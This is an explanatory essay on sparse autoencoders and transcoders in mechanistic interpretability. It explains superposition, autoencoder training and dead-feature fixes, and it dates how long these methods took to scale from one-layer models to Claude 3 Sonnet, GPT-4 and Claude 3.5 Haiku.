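# From toy models to frontier models: how long interpretability methods took to scale, and how much had to be rebuilt

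## Background: how sparse autoencoders and transcoders read a language model

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by taking apart its internal computation. A language model works on long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Both tools re-express those lists as a handful of items that a person can often name, such as Arabic script or Polish surnames. Researchers first built these tools for very small models and later for commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and some of Anthropic's Claude models.

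### The transformer layer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Almost every current model is a transformer, a stack of layers that share one design. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also marks a direction in a space with one dimension per number. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

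If $x$ is the residual stream at the start of a layer, the layer makes two additions to it:

$$x' = x + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

Each $\text{attn}_h$ is an attention head, which copies information from the vectors of other tokens, usually earlier ones, into the vector of the current token. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which consists of neurons, then processes each token's vector separately. In the simplest design, neuron $i$ takes a weighted sum of the entries of $x'$, adds a constant, and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its own fixed output vector by this activation and adds the product to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

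An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and everything they pass to later layers has to fit into the stream.

### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

Neurons were the obvious place to start reading a model, because ReLU acts on each one separately. The individual entries of the residual stream aren't natural units in the same way, because one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing what the model computes. If each neuron stood for one concept, interpreting a model would be a large job of cataloguing neurons.

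Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic, and you can infer very little about the input from knowing that one is active.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction, with a number for how strongly the property is present. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent far more than $n$ features if their directions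 are allowed to overlap slightly.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. The inputs were artificial lists of feature values, where each value was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed each list into fewer numbers, $h = Wx$, and then rebuilt it as $\text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$. In one experiment, it had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When all five were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more than two.

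The ReLU makes the difference because it can remove the interference between features when only one is active. Suppose feature $i$ has the value 1 and all others are 0. The network then reconstructs any other feature $j$ as $\text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)$, where $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the two features' directions, and the correct value is 0. If the directions are more than 90° apart, the product is negative and the ReLU erases it. If they are somewhat closer, a slightly negative $b_j$ can push the sum below zero. Interference returns only when several features are active at once and their overlaps add up, which is rare when features are rare. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a nonlinear decoder suppresses interference but also shrinks the values that should survive.

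"Toy Models of Superposition" says it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. A year later, experiments on a one-layer language model made Bricken and colleagues more confident that some version of the superposition hypothesis is true, but they also found that related features cluster in similar directions, whereas the toy models spread features out evenly.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition by forcing them to use very few neurons at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain why with an example of one on/off neuron and four equally likely situations, A to D, which never coincide and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always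 guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Mixing two meanings in one neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though the example involves no superposition. This pushed them toward leaving the model as it is and decomposing its activations afterwards.

### The sparse autoencoder of 2023

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that does this decomposition. It takes a vector of activations from the language model, expresses it as a few active features out of a very large set, and tries to rebuild the original vector from them. The basic form, as Bricken and colleagues trained it, is:

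$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The symbols stand for the following:

- $x$ is the activation vector, with $n$ entries. In the 2023 work $n$ was 512, one entry for each neuron in the model's only MLP layer.
- $f$ holds the feature activations, $m$ numbers that are zero or positive, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$. Bricken and colleagues looked most closely at a run with 4,096 features.
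- $W_e$ is the encoder matrix, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Row $i$ is the direction along which the encoder measures $x$ to decide how active feature $i$ is.
- $b_e$ holds one constant per feature. A negative value works as a threshold, so that a weak match leaves the feature at zero.
- $W_d$ is the decoder matrix, with $n$ rows and $m$ columns. Column $i$, written $d_i$, is the direction of feature $i$ and has length 1. The full set of columns is often called the dictionary.
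- $b_d$ is a vector that the autoencoder subtracts before encoding and adds back after decoding, so that features describe departures from a typical activation.
- $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalises feature activity.

The decoder computes $\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i$, a weighted sum of directions plus a bias. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to reduce the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ over billions of activation vectors (about 8 billion in the 2023 runs), while the language model stays frozen. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the features should represent. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and proposes a meaning for it.

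The word "feature" can mean either a property that the language model represents or a unit that the autoencoder learns. The unit is meant to match such a property, but the loss doesn't guarantee that it does. From here on, "feature" means the learned unit unless the context indicates otherwise.

### A worked example in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors found that three equally important, equally rare features form an equilateral triangle, so we use three directions of length 1 at 120° to each other: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-\frac{1}{2}, \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$ and $d_3 = (-\frac{1}{2}, -\frac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$. The dot product of any two is $-\frac{1}{2}$. We set both biases to zero and make each row of the encoder equal to the matching $d_i$, so the encoder projects its input onto the three directions and applies ReLU.

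If the input is $x = 2d_1$, one feature with strength 2, the projections are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns them into $f = (2, 0, 0)$, and the decoder returns $2d_1$ exactly, even though the three features share two dimensions.

If the input is instead $x = 2d_1 + 2d_2$, its projection onto $d_1$ is $2 - 1 = 1$, because the $2d_2$ term contributes −1. By symmetry, the projection onto $d_2$ is also 1, and the one onto $d_3$ is −2. So $f = (1, 1, 0)$, and the decoder returns $d_1 + d_2$. The right two features are active, but at half their correct values. The reconstruction error is $d_1 + d_2$, a vector of length 1, so the squared error is 1.

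The error arises because the encoder computes each feature's activation in one step, without correcting for the others. The dictionary could have rebuilt the input perfectly from the activations $(2, 2, 0)$. A slower search could find better activations, but Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself could not use, since the model's own layers have much the same form as the encoder.

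With all three features at strength 2, the directions cancel and $x$ is the zero vector. The autoencoder's output has no active features and a squared error of zero, even though all three features are present. Low error therefore doesn't prove that the reading is correct, and the method depends on few features being active together.

### Measuring sparsity and error

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. In the example it is 1 for the first input and 2 for the second. A low L0 makes a decomposition readable, but training cannot minimise L0 directly because it is a count. It jumps when a feature switches on and is flat everywhere else, so the training algorithm has no slope to follow.

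The last term of the loss, $\lambda \sum_i f_i$, is the L1 penalty, the usual stand-in for the number of active features. It is proportional to their total activation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that this penalty pushes every active feature toward zero, including those that should be active. In the triangle example, when the input is $2d_1$ and only the first feature is active, the loss is $(2 - f_1)^2 + \lambda f_1$, which is smallest at $f_1 = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the minimum is at 1.8 even though the true value is 2. The columns of $W_d$ have a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink the activations and lengthen the directions, which would reduce the penalty without making the activations any sparser.

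Raw squared error is hard to compare between models because some have larger activations than others. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than the baseline. Suppose the triangle's inputs are single features at strength 2 and pairs at strength 2, with the three directions equally common. The mean is then the origin and every input has squared length 4, so the normalised error is $p/4$, where $p$ is the share of inputs that are pairs.

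The remaining problem is dead features, which never activate over a long sample of text. They take up memory and computation and explain nothing. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) set the sample at 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues adopted the same threshold. This cut-off is a convention, and a feature for something that turns up once in 50 million tokens would probably count as dead.

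### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Because a transcoder imitates the layer's computation, researchers can substitute it for the layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* because a typical SAE feature combines very many neurons, and tracing its effect through an MLP layer requires accounting for all of them at once.

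An attribution graph also follows effects from layer to layer. For one prompt, it maps how much each feature contributed to later features and to the model's output, so a researcher can trace an answer back through the steps that produced it.

Recent work weakens the premise behind these methods, that neurons are the wrong unit. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) scored neurons and transcoder features on how distinguishable the texts that activate them are. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse on their broader range of activations. The paper also found that many transcoder features are nearly copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Google's Gemma models, these copies account for 58% to 83% of all feature activations, depending on model size. The other features vary more from one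 training run to the next.

Transcoders kept a clear advantage on narrow concepts. In a search for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in about 76% of cases and the best neuron in almost none. These results come from open models of modest size, mostly from their later layers. They weaken the claim that learned features are needed everywhere, but there is still a good case for them where concepts are rare and specific.

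In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues named scaling to frontier models as one of the most important questions ahead. They had studied about the simplest language model with an MLP layer, and their autoencoder with 4,096 features had roughly 4 million parameters. An autoencoder with a hundred features per neuron, for a single MLP layer 10,000 neurons wide, would have about 20 billion, and they thought that training it might cost more than training the language model had.

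## What counts as the lag: start dates, end dates and the gaps between them

On 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues answered the question of scale by publishing features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They described the one-layer result as eight months old. It had been published on 4 October 2023, 230 days or about seven and a half months earlier. That figure measures the lag from one paper to another. Other start and end dates are defensible, and for sparse autoencoders some of them give a lag of more than three years.

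### Three points to measure between

A method passes three points on its way from a first experiment to practical use:

- The toy-scale demonstration is the first published evidence that the method works, on a model far smaller than those in commercial use.
- The frontier demonstration is the first published evidence that the method yields interpretable results on a model in a leading developer's production line.
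- Working use begins when a decision about a model, such as a finding in an audit before release, rests on the method's output.

The 230 days between a toy-scale demonstration and a frontier demonstration are the right measure of how long it takes to move a method to a large model. Someone who needs a tool ready for an audit has to count up to working use, which takes longer. Working use is also harder to date, because papers carry a publication date but a company doesn't have to disclose which tools influenced a decision.

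### Candidate starts for sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding, the idea of describing data as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, goes back at least to work by Olshausen and Field in 1996. Counting from the idea alone would make the lag 28 years, a figure that wouldn't help anyone plan research.

Olshausen also co-wrote the earliest candidate that concerns a transformer, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The team learned one dictionary for the output vectors of all twelve layers of BERT, a language model from Google. They hypothesized that each vector is a sparse sum of "transformer factors", just as the vector for "apple" might combine fruit, dessert and mobile phones. One factor responded to "left" in the sense of departing. At layer 4, its activation alone separated the verb from other uses of the word with an F1 score (a combined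 measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech. This result covers only one factor and one word, so it shows that good factors exist but not how common they are.

Yun and colleagues used an iterative search, not an autoencoder, to work out how active each factor was. The search had to be repeated for every vector, whereas an SAE's encoder needs a single step. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods of this kind and abandoned them, partly because SAEs scale more easily to very large datasets. March 2021 is therefore a start date for the goal but not for SAEs.

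*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., September 2022) is another possible start date because it listed three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, extract the features afterwards with dictionary learning, or combine the two. Anthropic's team worked through this list over the following year. Training models with sparse activations didn't produce readable neurons, and standard dictionary learning overfitted. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team also began with tiny networks that classify handwritten digits, with 16 to 64 neurons per layer, because it expected them to be easier than language models. They were harder than expected, and the team moved on. Anthropic had a method that worked on a one-layer model by October 2023, 13 months after the toy models paper. Bringing that method to Claude 3 Sonnet took less time.

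The sparse autoencoder enters this timeline with Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. They wrote it in response to the September 2022 paper and did their follow-up work in January and February 2023, which dates the report to around December 2022. They generated artificial activations from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions, then trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct them. To their slight surprise, the learned directions matched the known ones across an almost tenfold range of L1 penalties.

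The same method gave unclear results on a six-layer transformer that the authors had trained themselves. A language model's true features are unknown, so they needed indirect checks, such as training dictionaries of different sizes and seeing whether the smaller one's features reappeared in the larger. The results differed so much from those on artificial data that the authors wanted further experiments before drawing conclusions. In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge then tried an even smaller model, with a 16-dimensional residual stream, and its results looked much more like those on artificial data. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the artificial-data experiment and concluded that the method had struggled on real models but showed some promise "at least for extremely small models". This work falls short of a toy-scale demonstration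 because the convincing evidence came from artificial data rather than from a language model.

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart, Sharkey and colleagues supplied the missing evidence in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They found that their features were more interpretable than those from comparable methods, and they called the approach scalable because it used orders of magnitude less computing power than training the language models had. Bricken and colleagues published two or three weeks later and were much less confident that the computing power needed would stay low for large models. The blogger gboxo, in a chronology of the field, credits the two papers jointly with starting it.

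By the definition above, the lag starts with the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Starting instead with Anthropic's October paper, on 4 October 2023, makes the lag about half a month shorter and has the advantage that the resulting 230 days measure how long one team took. But work at Anthropic began before that paper. Trenton Bricken, its first-listed author, had commented on Conjecture's report before publication and later replicated its artificial-data results at Anthropic. The October paper describes its autoencoder as similar to Sharkey's and treats the interim reports as independent work that led up to the Cunningham paper. Hoagy Cunningham, in turn, co-wrote the Claude 3 Sonnet paper.

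### Candidate starts for transcoders

Transcoders have a shorter prehistory. Dunefsky and colleagues trace the idea to Li and others, who proposed "MLP stretchers" in 2023, and to a note in Anthropic's January 2024 update that describes a transcoder without using the name. Anthropic's researchers found interpretable features but couldn't yet tell whether they were better or worse than those of an SAE. They also asked readers to treat the whole update like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. I would therefore count January 2024 as the date of a proposal with encouraging first results rather than of a demonstration.

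*Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) reported transcoders for GPT-2 small on 30 April 2024. The full paper followed 48 days later, on 17 June, and covered models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The frontier demonstration came on 27 March 2025, when *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Simon Willison noted both papers on his blog the same day, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

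The table gives the gap from each start date to the frontier demonstration, dated 21 May 2024 for SAEs and 27 March 2025 for transcoders. If a start date has no exact day, the gap is measured between calendar months.

| Method | Candidate start | Date | Studied on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Yun and colleagues | March 2021 | 12-layer BERT | 38 months |
| SAE | Elhage and colleagues | September 2022 | artificial data | 20 months |
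| SAE | Conjecture | about December 2022 | artificial data, six-layer transformer | 17 months |
| SAE | Cunningham and colleagues | September 2023 | small language models | 8 months |
| SAE | Bricken and colleagues | 4 October 2023 | one-layer transformer | 230 days |
| Transcoder | Anthropic, note | January 2024 | unnamed model | 14 months |
| Transcoder | Dunefsky and colleagues, post | 30 April 2024 | GPT-2 small | 331 days |
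| Transcoder | Dunefsky and colleagues, paper | 17 June 2024 | models up to 1.4 billion parameters | 283 days |

Gao and colleagues published their GPT-4 autoencoder on 6 June 2024, 16 days after the Claude 3 Sonnet paper and 246 days after the one-layer result. The 246-day gap is a weaker measure of how long scaling takes, because it runs from an Anthropic result to an OpenAI one and includes the time OpenAI needed to take up the idea, if it got the idea from Anthropic at all.

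Transcoders took 283 days to scale and SAEs took 230, even though transcoders started from much larger models. The transcoder target was also more demanding. Ameisen and colleagues covered every MLP layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whereas Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs at a single point halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Because the starting models and targets both differed, the gap is poor evidence that one method is harder to scale than the other.

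### Hard cases at the frontier end

If "frontier" meant the most capable model a developer offers, neither Claude 3 Sonnet nor Claude 3.5 Haiku would qualify. Claude 3 Sonnet was the medium-sized model of its line, and Templeton and colleagues used the larger Claude 3 Opus to grade how well the features matched their descriptions. Claude 3.5 Haiku belonged to Anthropic's smallest class of models. Under that definition, the date for SAEs would move to the GPT-4 paper at the earliest, and transcoders would have no frontier demonstration in March 2025.

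The production-line definition is looser but easier to apply. Anthropic did not publish the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders cannot calculate how many times larger it is than the one-layer model, but they can check whether customers were using it. Templeton and colleagues worked on the fine-tuned version then in production, so it clearly counts as a commercial model, even though it wasn't the largest.

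A method can also change as it is scaled up. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the MLP outputs of all later layers, while the 2024 transcoders each imitated one layer. If the cross-layer version counts as a new method, its lag is zero, because they trained it on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same project. If it counts as a transcoder, the lag is 283 days. The longer figure seems more informative, since the cross-layer design builds on the earlier one and the attribution method is largely the same as Dunefsky's.

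Publication dates also don't show work that laboratories do in parallel. In January 2024, at most 119 days after the one-layer paper, Anthropic reported features from an 8-layer transformer and preliminary ones from models with billions of parameters. Many of the preliminary features responded to the same concept in several languages. So at least 111 of the 230 days came after the method had produced readable features on models far beyond toy scale. The team had only moderate confidence in its descriptions of the 8-layer features, and much of the remaining time may have gone into larger dictionaries and better checks. The published lag is probably longer than the first successful large run took, but it is shorter than the whole effort, because Anthropic began working on the problem well before October 2023.

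### The age of the model as a second clock

The lag is a method's age when it reaches a commercial model. A separate measure is the time from the model's first release to the publication of the results.

| Model | Released | Results published | Age of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 March 2024 | 21 May 2024 | 78 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 June 2024 | about 15 months |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | autumn 2024 | 27 March 2025 | about 5 months |

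Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet 152 days after the one-layer paper, so about two thirds of the 230-day lag had passed before the public could use the model. The choice of model therefore set a minimum for the lag. An older model might have given an earlier end date, and the January 2024 results suggest that this was possible. GPT-4 set no such minimum, since it was already about seven months old when the one-layer paper came out.

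A model's age when results appear matters most to anyone who wants to inspect it before release, and none of the three demonstrations came close to being that early. Release dates are only a rough guide to age, because a developer has the finished weights before the public does and can start training its tools earlier. Still, the choice of start date matters. The lags for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 differ by 16 days when counted from the one-layer paper, but by about a year when counted from each model's release.

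## Sparse autoencoders from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, October 2023 to May 2024

Anthropic's interpretability team changed the form of its sparse autoencoder very little between a one-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet. The encoder still had a single ReLU layer, the decoder was still linear, and an L1 penalty still kept most features at zero. The team changed the training recipe a great deal, mainly because features kept dying as the dictionaries grew.

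### The one-layer experiment

Bricken and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. They suspected that training on a very large number of tokens would give the model cleaner internal representations, so they deliberately overtrained it, which takes little compute at this size. A small model probably also has fewer features, so a small dictionary might cover most of them.

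In a one-layer model, only a linear map and a rescaling step stand between the MLP layer and the scores for the next token. Each feature therefore raises or lowers those scores almost in proportion to its activation, and a researcher can estimate its effect by multiplying its direction by the output weights. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this linear structure makes it more likely that features in this model are directions, and less likely that the result carries over to deeper models. Other groups' results on models with several layers partly reassured them.

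Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on the MLP activations, ranging from 512 features (one per neuron) to 131,072 (256 per neuron), and more training data made the features look sharper. To measure how much of the layer a dictionary captured, they ran the transformer with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real MLP activations, and compared the rise in loss with the rise caused by setting those activations to zero. The 4,096-feature reconstruction raised the loss 21% as much as zeroing did, so the features recovered 79% of what the layer contributes. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading too much into these percentages, because they expected a long tail of features in which each further gain takes more features than the last.

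### How the team judged the features

Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a single metric of dictionary quality but didn't find one. A measure of total information seemed promising but didn't track how interpretable the features looked. They instead read features by hand, checked how often each one fired, monitored the reconstruction error, and tested the method on toy models where they knew the right answer.

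For a few features they could be more exact. They picked contexts that are easy to define, such as Arabic script and DNA sequences, and scored each piece of text $s$ by

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

which is high when the text is much more probable in that context than in the training data overall. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. The share depends heavily on how strongly the feature fires. It is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5. The feature also had the expected effect on the output, since removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

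The team chose these features because they were easy to check, so they are little evidence of what a typical feature is like. To assess typical features, Bricken and colleagues used Claude. It read passages on which a feature fired, wrote an explanation, and used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on other text. Its predictions correlated with the real activations much better for features than for neurons. In a second test, Claude judged from the explanation whether a feature makes a given next token more likely. Half of the tokens were among the feature's top tokens and half were random, so guessing would give 50%. Claude averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons. A separate rating by a human also favoured the features.

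A feature can have a clear explanation and still reflect only the training text, not the model. The team therefore shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the scrambled version. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, and the team couldn't make much sense of the others. They also trained a second transformer that differed from the original only in its random starting point. The median feature's activations had a correlation of 0.72 with those of its counterpart in the second model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. These two controls are stronger evidence that the features belong to the model than the 74% figure is, and both were practical only because the model was tiny.

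### Feature splitting

The number of features for a topic grows with the size of the dictionary, an effect that Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits, had one feature in the dictionary of 512 features, three in the dictionary of 4,096 and many more in the dictionary of 16,384.

Two of the three were easy to explain. One fires mainly on letters in base64 strings and the other mainly on digits. The digit feature is much less likely to predict another digit, probably because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token rarely follows another. The third had no obvious rule until the team decoded the strings that activated it most and found ordinary text. It separates base64-encoded text from other base64 data, a distinction nobody had been looking for.

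Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is some ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary covers each cluster with a few broader features. If so, a dictionary can be useful without being exactly the right size, and a small one can summarize a large model. This matters for scaling because nobody knows how many features a commercial model has. The features do not form a strict tree, though, because some merge as the dictionary grows while others split.

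### The forecast of October 2023

An autoencoder with 100 features per neuron, on a layer 10,000 neurons wide, would have one million features. Each feature would need 10,000 encoder weights and 10,000 decoder weights, which gives the forecast of 20 billion parameters. Such an autoencoder might cost more to train than the language model, but Bricken and colleagues were optimistic because they saw much of the remaining work as an engineering and scaling problem, which large AI laboratories know how to handle.

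Part of that prediction was correct. For the Sonnet project, the team split each autoencoder across several accelerator chips, built a system to shuffle very large sets of stored activations, and wrote software to run many interdependent jobs. The team hired 10 people during 2023 and had 17 members by April 2024, and it estimated that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time positions. But dead features were not only an engineering problem of this kind, and the team's first remedies for them came from work on one-layer models.

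### Resampling and ghost gradients

Ordinary training cannot revive a dead feature. If the encoder's value for the feature is negative on every input, ReLU always returns zero, so small changes to the feature's weights don't affect the output and their gradient is zero. The L1 penalty makes dead features common because it pushes every active feature down, while the reconstruction error pushes a feature up only if its direction is useful, and most directions aren't useful early in training.

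Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling. At intervals during training, they reset the encoder weights of features that had not fired for many steps to match inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. A reset feature immediately fires again on such inputs, which gives it a second chance to find a useful direction. Resampling let a dictionary of a given size represent more features, but it didn't solve the problem for very wide dictionaries. Anthropic's February 2024 update reported that most features in those dictionaries fired extremely rarely, had no obvious meaning, and took up most of the autoencoder's capacity.

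Neel Nanda had replicated the one-layer work and noticed that these rare features had nearly identical encoder directions. The February update explains why. The 2023 encoder subtracted a bias vector from its input, so neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset reached the encoder as nearly constant numbers. The L1 penalty pushes down any feature that fires without having found a useful direction. Putting weights of the opposite sign on those constant inputs lowers a feature's activation just as a more negative encoder bias would, so all the failing features drifted the same way. The shared direction was a symptom of the L1 penalty killing features before they had found anything useful to represent.

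By then the team had also tried ghost gradients, an additional loss that applies only to dead features. It rewards them for predicting the error that the live features leave behind, and it replaces their ReLU with an exponential function, whose gradient is never zero, so they receive a training signal without having to fire first. Ghost gradients were a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in the first experiments on larger ones, which makes them the clearest case in this sequence of a misleading one-layer result. Anthropic had also found a bug in its implementation that marked all features as dead at the start of training, but fixing it made the training loss worse. Anthropic said it didn't understand well why or when the technique helped, and two months later it had dropped it.

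### The April 2024 recipe

The recipe in Anthropic's April 2024 update used neither resampling nor ghost gradients. The change that the team believed mattered most was to the penalty. In 2023 each feature's direction $d_i$ had a fixed length of 1 so that the autoencoder couldn't evade the penalty. The new version let the lengths vary and included them in the penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \, \|d_i\|_2$$

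Feature $i$ adds $f_i d_i$ to the reconstruction, a vector of length $f_i \|d_i\|$. Its penalty is $\lambda$ times this length, regardless of how much of the length comes from the activation and how much from the direction. A feature with activation 2 and a direction of length 1 has a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the activation is 0.02 and the direction has length 100, the contribution and the penalty are the same, whereas a penalty on the activation alone would be only $0.02\lambda$.

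The new version cannot fit anything that the old one couldn't. Anthropic pointed out that any trained autoencoder can be rescaled so that every direction has length 1, without changing its predictions or loss. This is done by dividing each direction by its length and multiplying the matching encoder row and bias by that length. So any improvement must come from how training reaches a good solution, and Anthropic didn't say why the new version reaches one more easily. One plausible reason is that a feature can now start small. The team gave the directions a length of about 0.1 and set the encoder equal to the transposed decoder. A new feature that fires then contributes only about a hundredth of the input's component along its direction ($0.1 \times 0.1$), so thousands of random features don't dominate the reconstruction at the start.

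Several other changes fit the February diagnosis:

- The penalty strength $\lambda$ started at zero and rose to its final value over the first 5% of training, which gave features time to find a direction before the penalty took full effect.
- The encoder no longer subtracted the bias vector, the step that had supplied failing features with constant inputs.
- The team rescaled all activations by a single constant, so that their average length was the square root of their dimension. The same $\lambda$ then meant roughly the same thing for models of different sizes, and 5 became the default.

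With this setup, fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training, so dead features needed no special treatment. The team scaled dictionaries to single-digit millions of features without trouble, on transformers of various sizes. At large sizes, the 2023 setup had often produced a higher loss, many dead features or many near-duplicates. Anthropic hadn't tested every change separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

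The update also gave results for small models, with 131,072 features in every run. The table shows those for $\lambda = 5$.

| Activations | L0 | Normalised error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 39 | 0.07 | 96% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 70 | 0.13 | 93% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 33 | 0.16 | 90% |

The same method worked on the one-layer and four-layer models, but at the same dictionary size, the number of active features and the error for MLP activations were both nearly twice as high on the four-layer model.

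In 2023 the team used a mixture of reading and rough indicators to decide which changes to adopt. By April 2024 it generally adopted a change if it consistently lowered the training loss by at least 1%, or if it made the setup simpler at about the same loss. This let the team treat autoencoders like any other machine learning problem. The team acknowledged in its update that the work "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective we care about".

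### Scaling laws from a four-layer model

Once there was a single number to minimise, Anthropic could use scaling laws, a technique from language model training. A scaling law is a curve fitted to many small runs that predicts the result of a large one. This is useful when the large run is too expensive to repeat.

For activations of a given width, the compute needed to train an autoencoder is roughly proportional to the number of features $m$ times the number of training steps $s$. The same amount of compute can therefore train a larger dictionary for fewer steps or a smaller one for more steps. The April study used the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. The team varied $m$ and $s$ widely, held the learning rate and other settings fixed, and looked for the combination with the lowest loss at each compute budget.

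Templeton and colleagues describe the same kind of sweep in the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, without naming the model they swept. The lowest achievable loss fell approximately as a power law in the budget $C$. The best number of features and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, and the number of features grew somewhat faster. Since the product of the two is proportional to the budget, this amounts to

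$$m^* \propto C^{\alpha}, \qquad s^* \propto C^{1-\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ above one half. If $\alpha$ were 0.6, a figure chosen only for illustration, a budget 100 times larger would call for about 16 times as many features and 6 times as many steps.

The team used this analysis to set the number of training steps for its largest Sonnet run. It also found that the best learning rate fell as the compute budget grew, extrapolated that trend, and searched only a narrow range around the prediction. The scaling law seems to have influenced dictionary size less, since the three Sonnet dictionaries have $2^{20}$, $2^{22}$ and $2^{25}$ features, which look like round numbers picked in advance.

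The April update warned of two ways an extrapolation like this could go wrong. The details of the trends probably depend on the model and the layer, and the link between low loss and useful features is imperfect and might break down at large enough scale. A loss curve alone can't show when that link breaks down.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

The 2023 autoencoders were trained on MLP activations, and the Sonnet ones on the residual stream halfway through the model. Templeton and colleagues made this change partly because the residual stream usually has a quarter as many dimensions as an MLP layer, so an autoencoder with the same number of features needs fewer weights. In the 2023 forecast, this would reduce 20 billion parameters to about 5 billion. They also expected the middle of the model to contain the most interesting abstract features.

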